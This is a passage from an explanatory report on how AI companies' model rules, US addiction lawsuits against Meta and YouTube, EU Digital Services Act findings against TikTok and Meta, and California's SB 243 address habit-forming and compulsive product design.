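Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under its rules, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

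OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October 2025 it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to say that they should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These rules are meant to make the objective depend on what people want instead of how much they use the product. But in the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Habit also raises return visits, so a company that selected products on this measure would again be selecting partly for habit.

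Anthropic's standard is closer to the user's stated preferences but harder to apply. One request for help with an email doesn't show whether the person has made the same request every morning for a year or has tried to stop. Memory of past conversations would help with the first question, and the model could ask the user about the second. Rules for a model's replies also don't cover the rest of the product, such as when the app sends notifications. No published trial appears to measure whether people form weaker habits with models trained under such rules.

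### The K.G.M. verdict and later settlements

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The judge denied both companies a new trial in June. Both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

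US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the jurors had to disregard the content K.G.M. saw. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers focused instead on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, a lower standard than proving it was the only cause.

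The evidence of compulsion included K.G.M.'s testimony that she was on social media all day as a child and that likes and notifications gave her a "rush". This describes heavy use and wanting, and it becomes evidence of compulsive use, as defined earlier, if she continued while the use was harming her. The jury did find harm. Meta attributed her difficulties to her home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

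YouTube relied on its logs, which showed that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of one minute a day since the feature began. That makes Shorts a less likely source of the harm, but an average over several years can hide months of heavy use.

Meta has since settled several other cases. In August it reached agreements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory and promised changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In October it settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. The settlements don't establish whether any of the users involved was addicted.

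The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that part of the August agreement depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as daily limits on screen time. This condition fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a platform that becomes less addictive on its own can lose users' time to its rivals. In the same model, a limit on screen time can make platforms less addictive and leave users better off.

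Not every plaintiff has succeeded. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

### European action on addictive design

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Under the Act, the European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok had not adequately assessed the effects of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July.

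The Commission's signs of compulsive TikTok use included how much minors used the app at night and how often people reopened it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*. The Commission also cited research that a constant supply of new content can put people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour, IT-Online reports. Frequent reopening is better evidence of habit than of compulsion. Use at night is more worrying because minors can lose sleep, but usage logs don't record whether they had meant to stop. TikTok's duty is to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to diagnose individual users.

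Most of the proposed changes would reduce the direct effect of the system's actions on use. TikTok would phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Meta would turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less focused on engagement, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which considers the legal basis contestable.

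A further preliminary finding against TikTok in November concerns its recommendation objective. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a criterion for recommendations and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. The Commission argues that pressing "not interested" may have little effect because watch time counts for more. It was concerned about repeated exposure to videos on subjects such as sadness and body image, but the change would also remove one of the main rewards for building habits. If TikTok continued to count likes or return visits, part of the incentive would remain.

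None of these findings is final or carries a fine yet, but fines could reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and has also rejected the November ones. In early September, a Commission spokesperson said that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered anything that would allow the Commission to close the case (Eunews, 2026).

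### The clause that California dropped

The original bill for SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, addressed variable-reward schedules. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, or from encouraging more use. Legislators removed this clause before the governor signed the bill in October 2025.

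The clause would have been hard to apply because chatbots' answers vary partly at random, so almost any good answer could count as an unpredictable reward. A narrower ban on deliberately timed rewards would have been easier to enforce, since regulators could look for the timing rule in the product's design.

The law as signed has a simpler rule for users the operator knows to be minors. During continuing use, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. The reminder depends on elapsed time, so operators don't need to measure habit or compulsion. A teenager who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes at a time might never see it.
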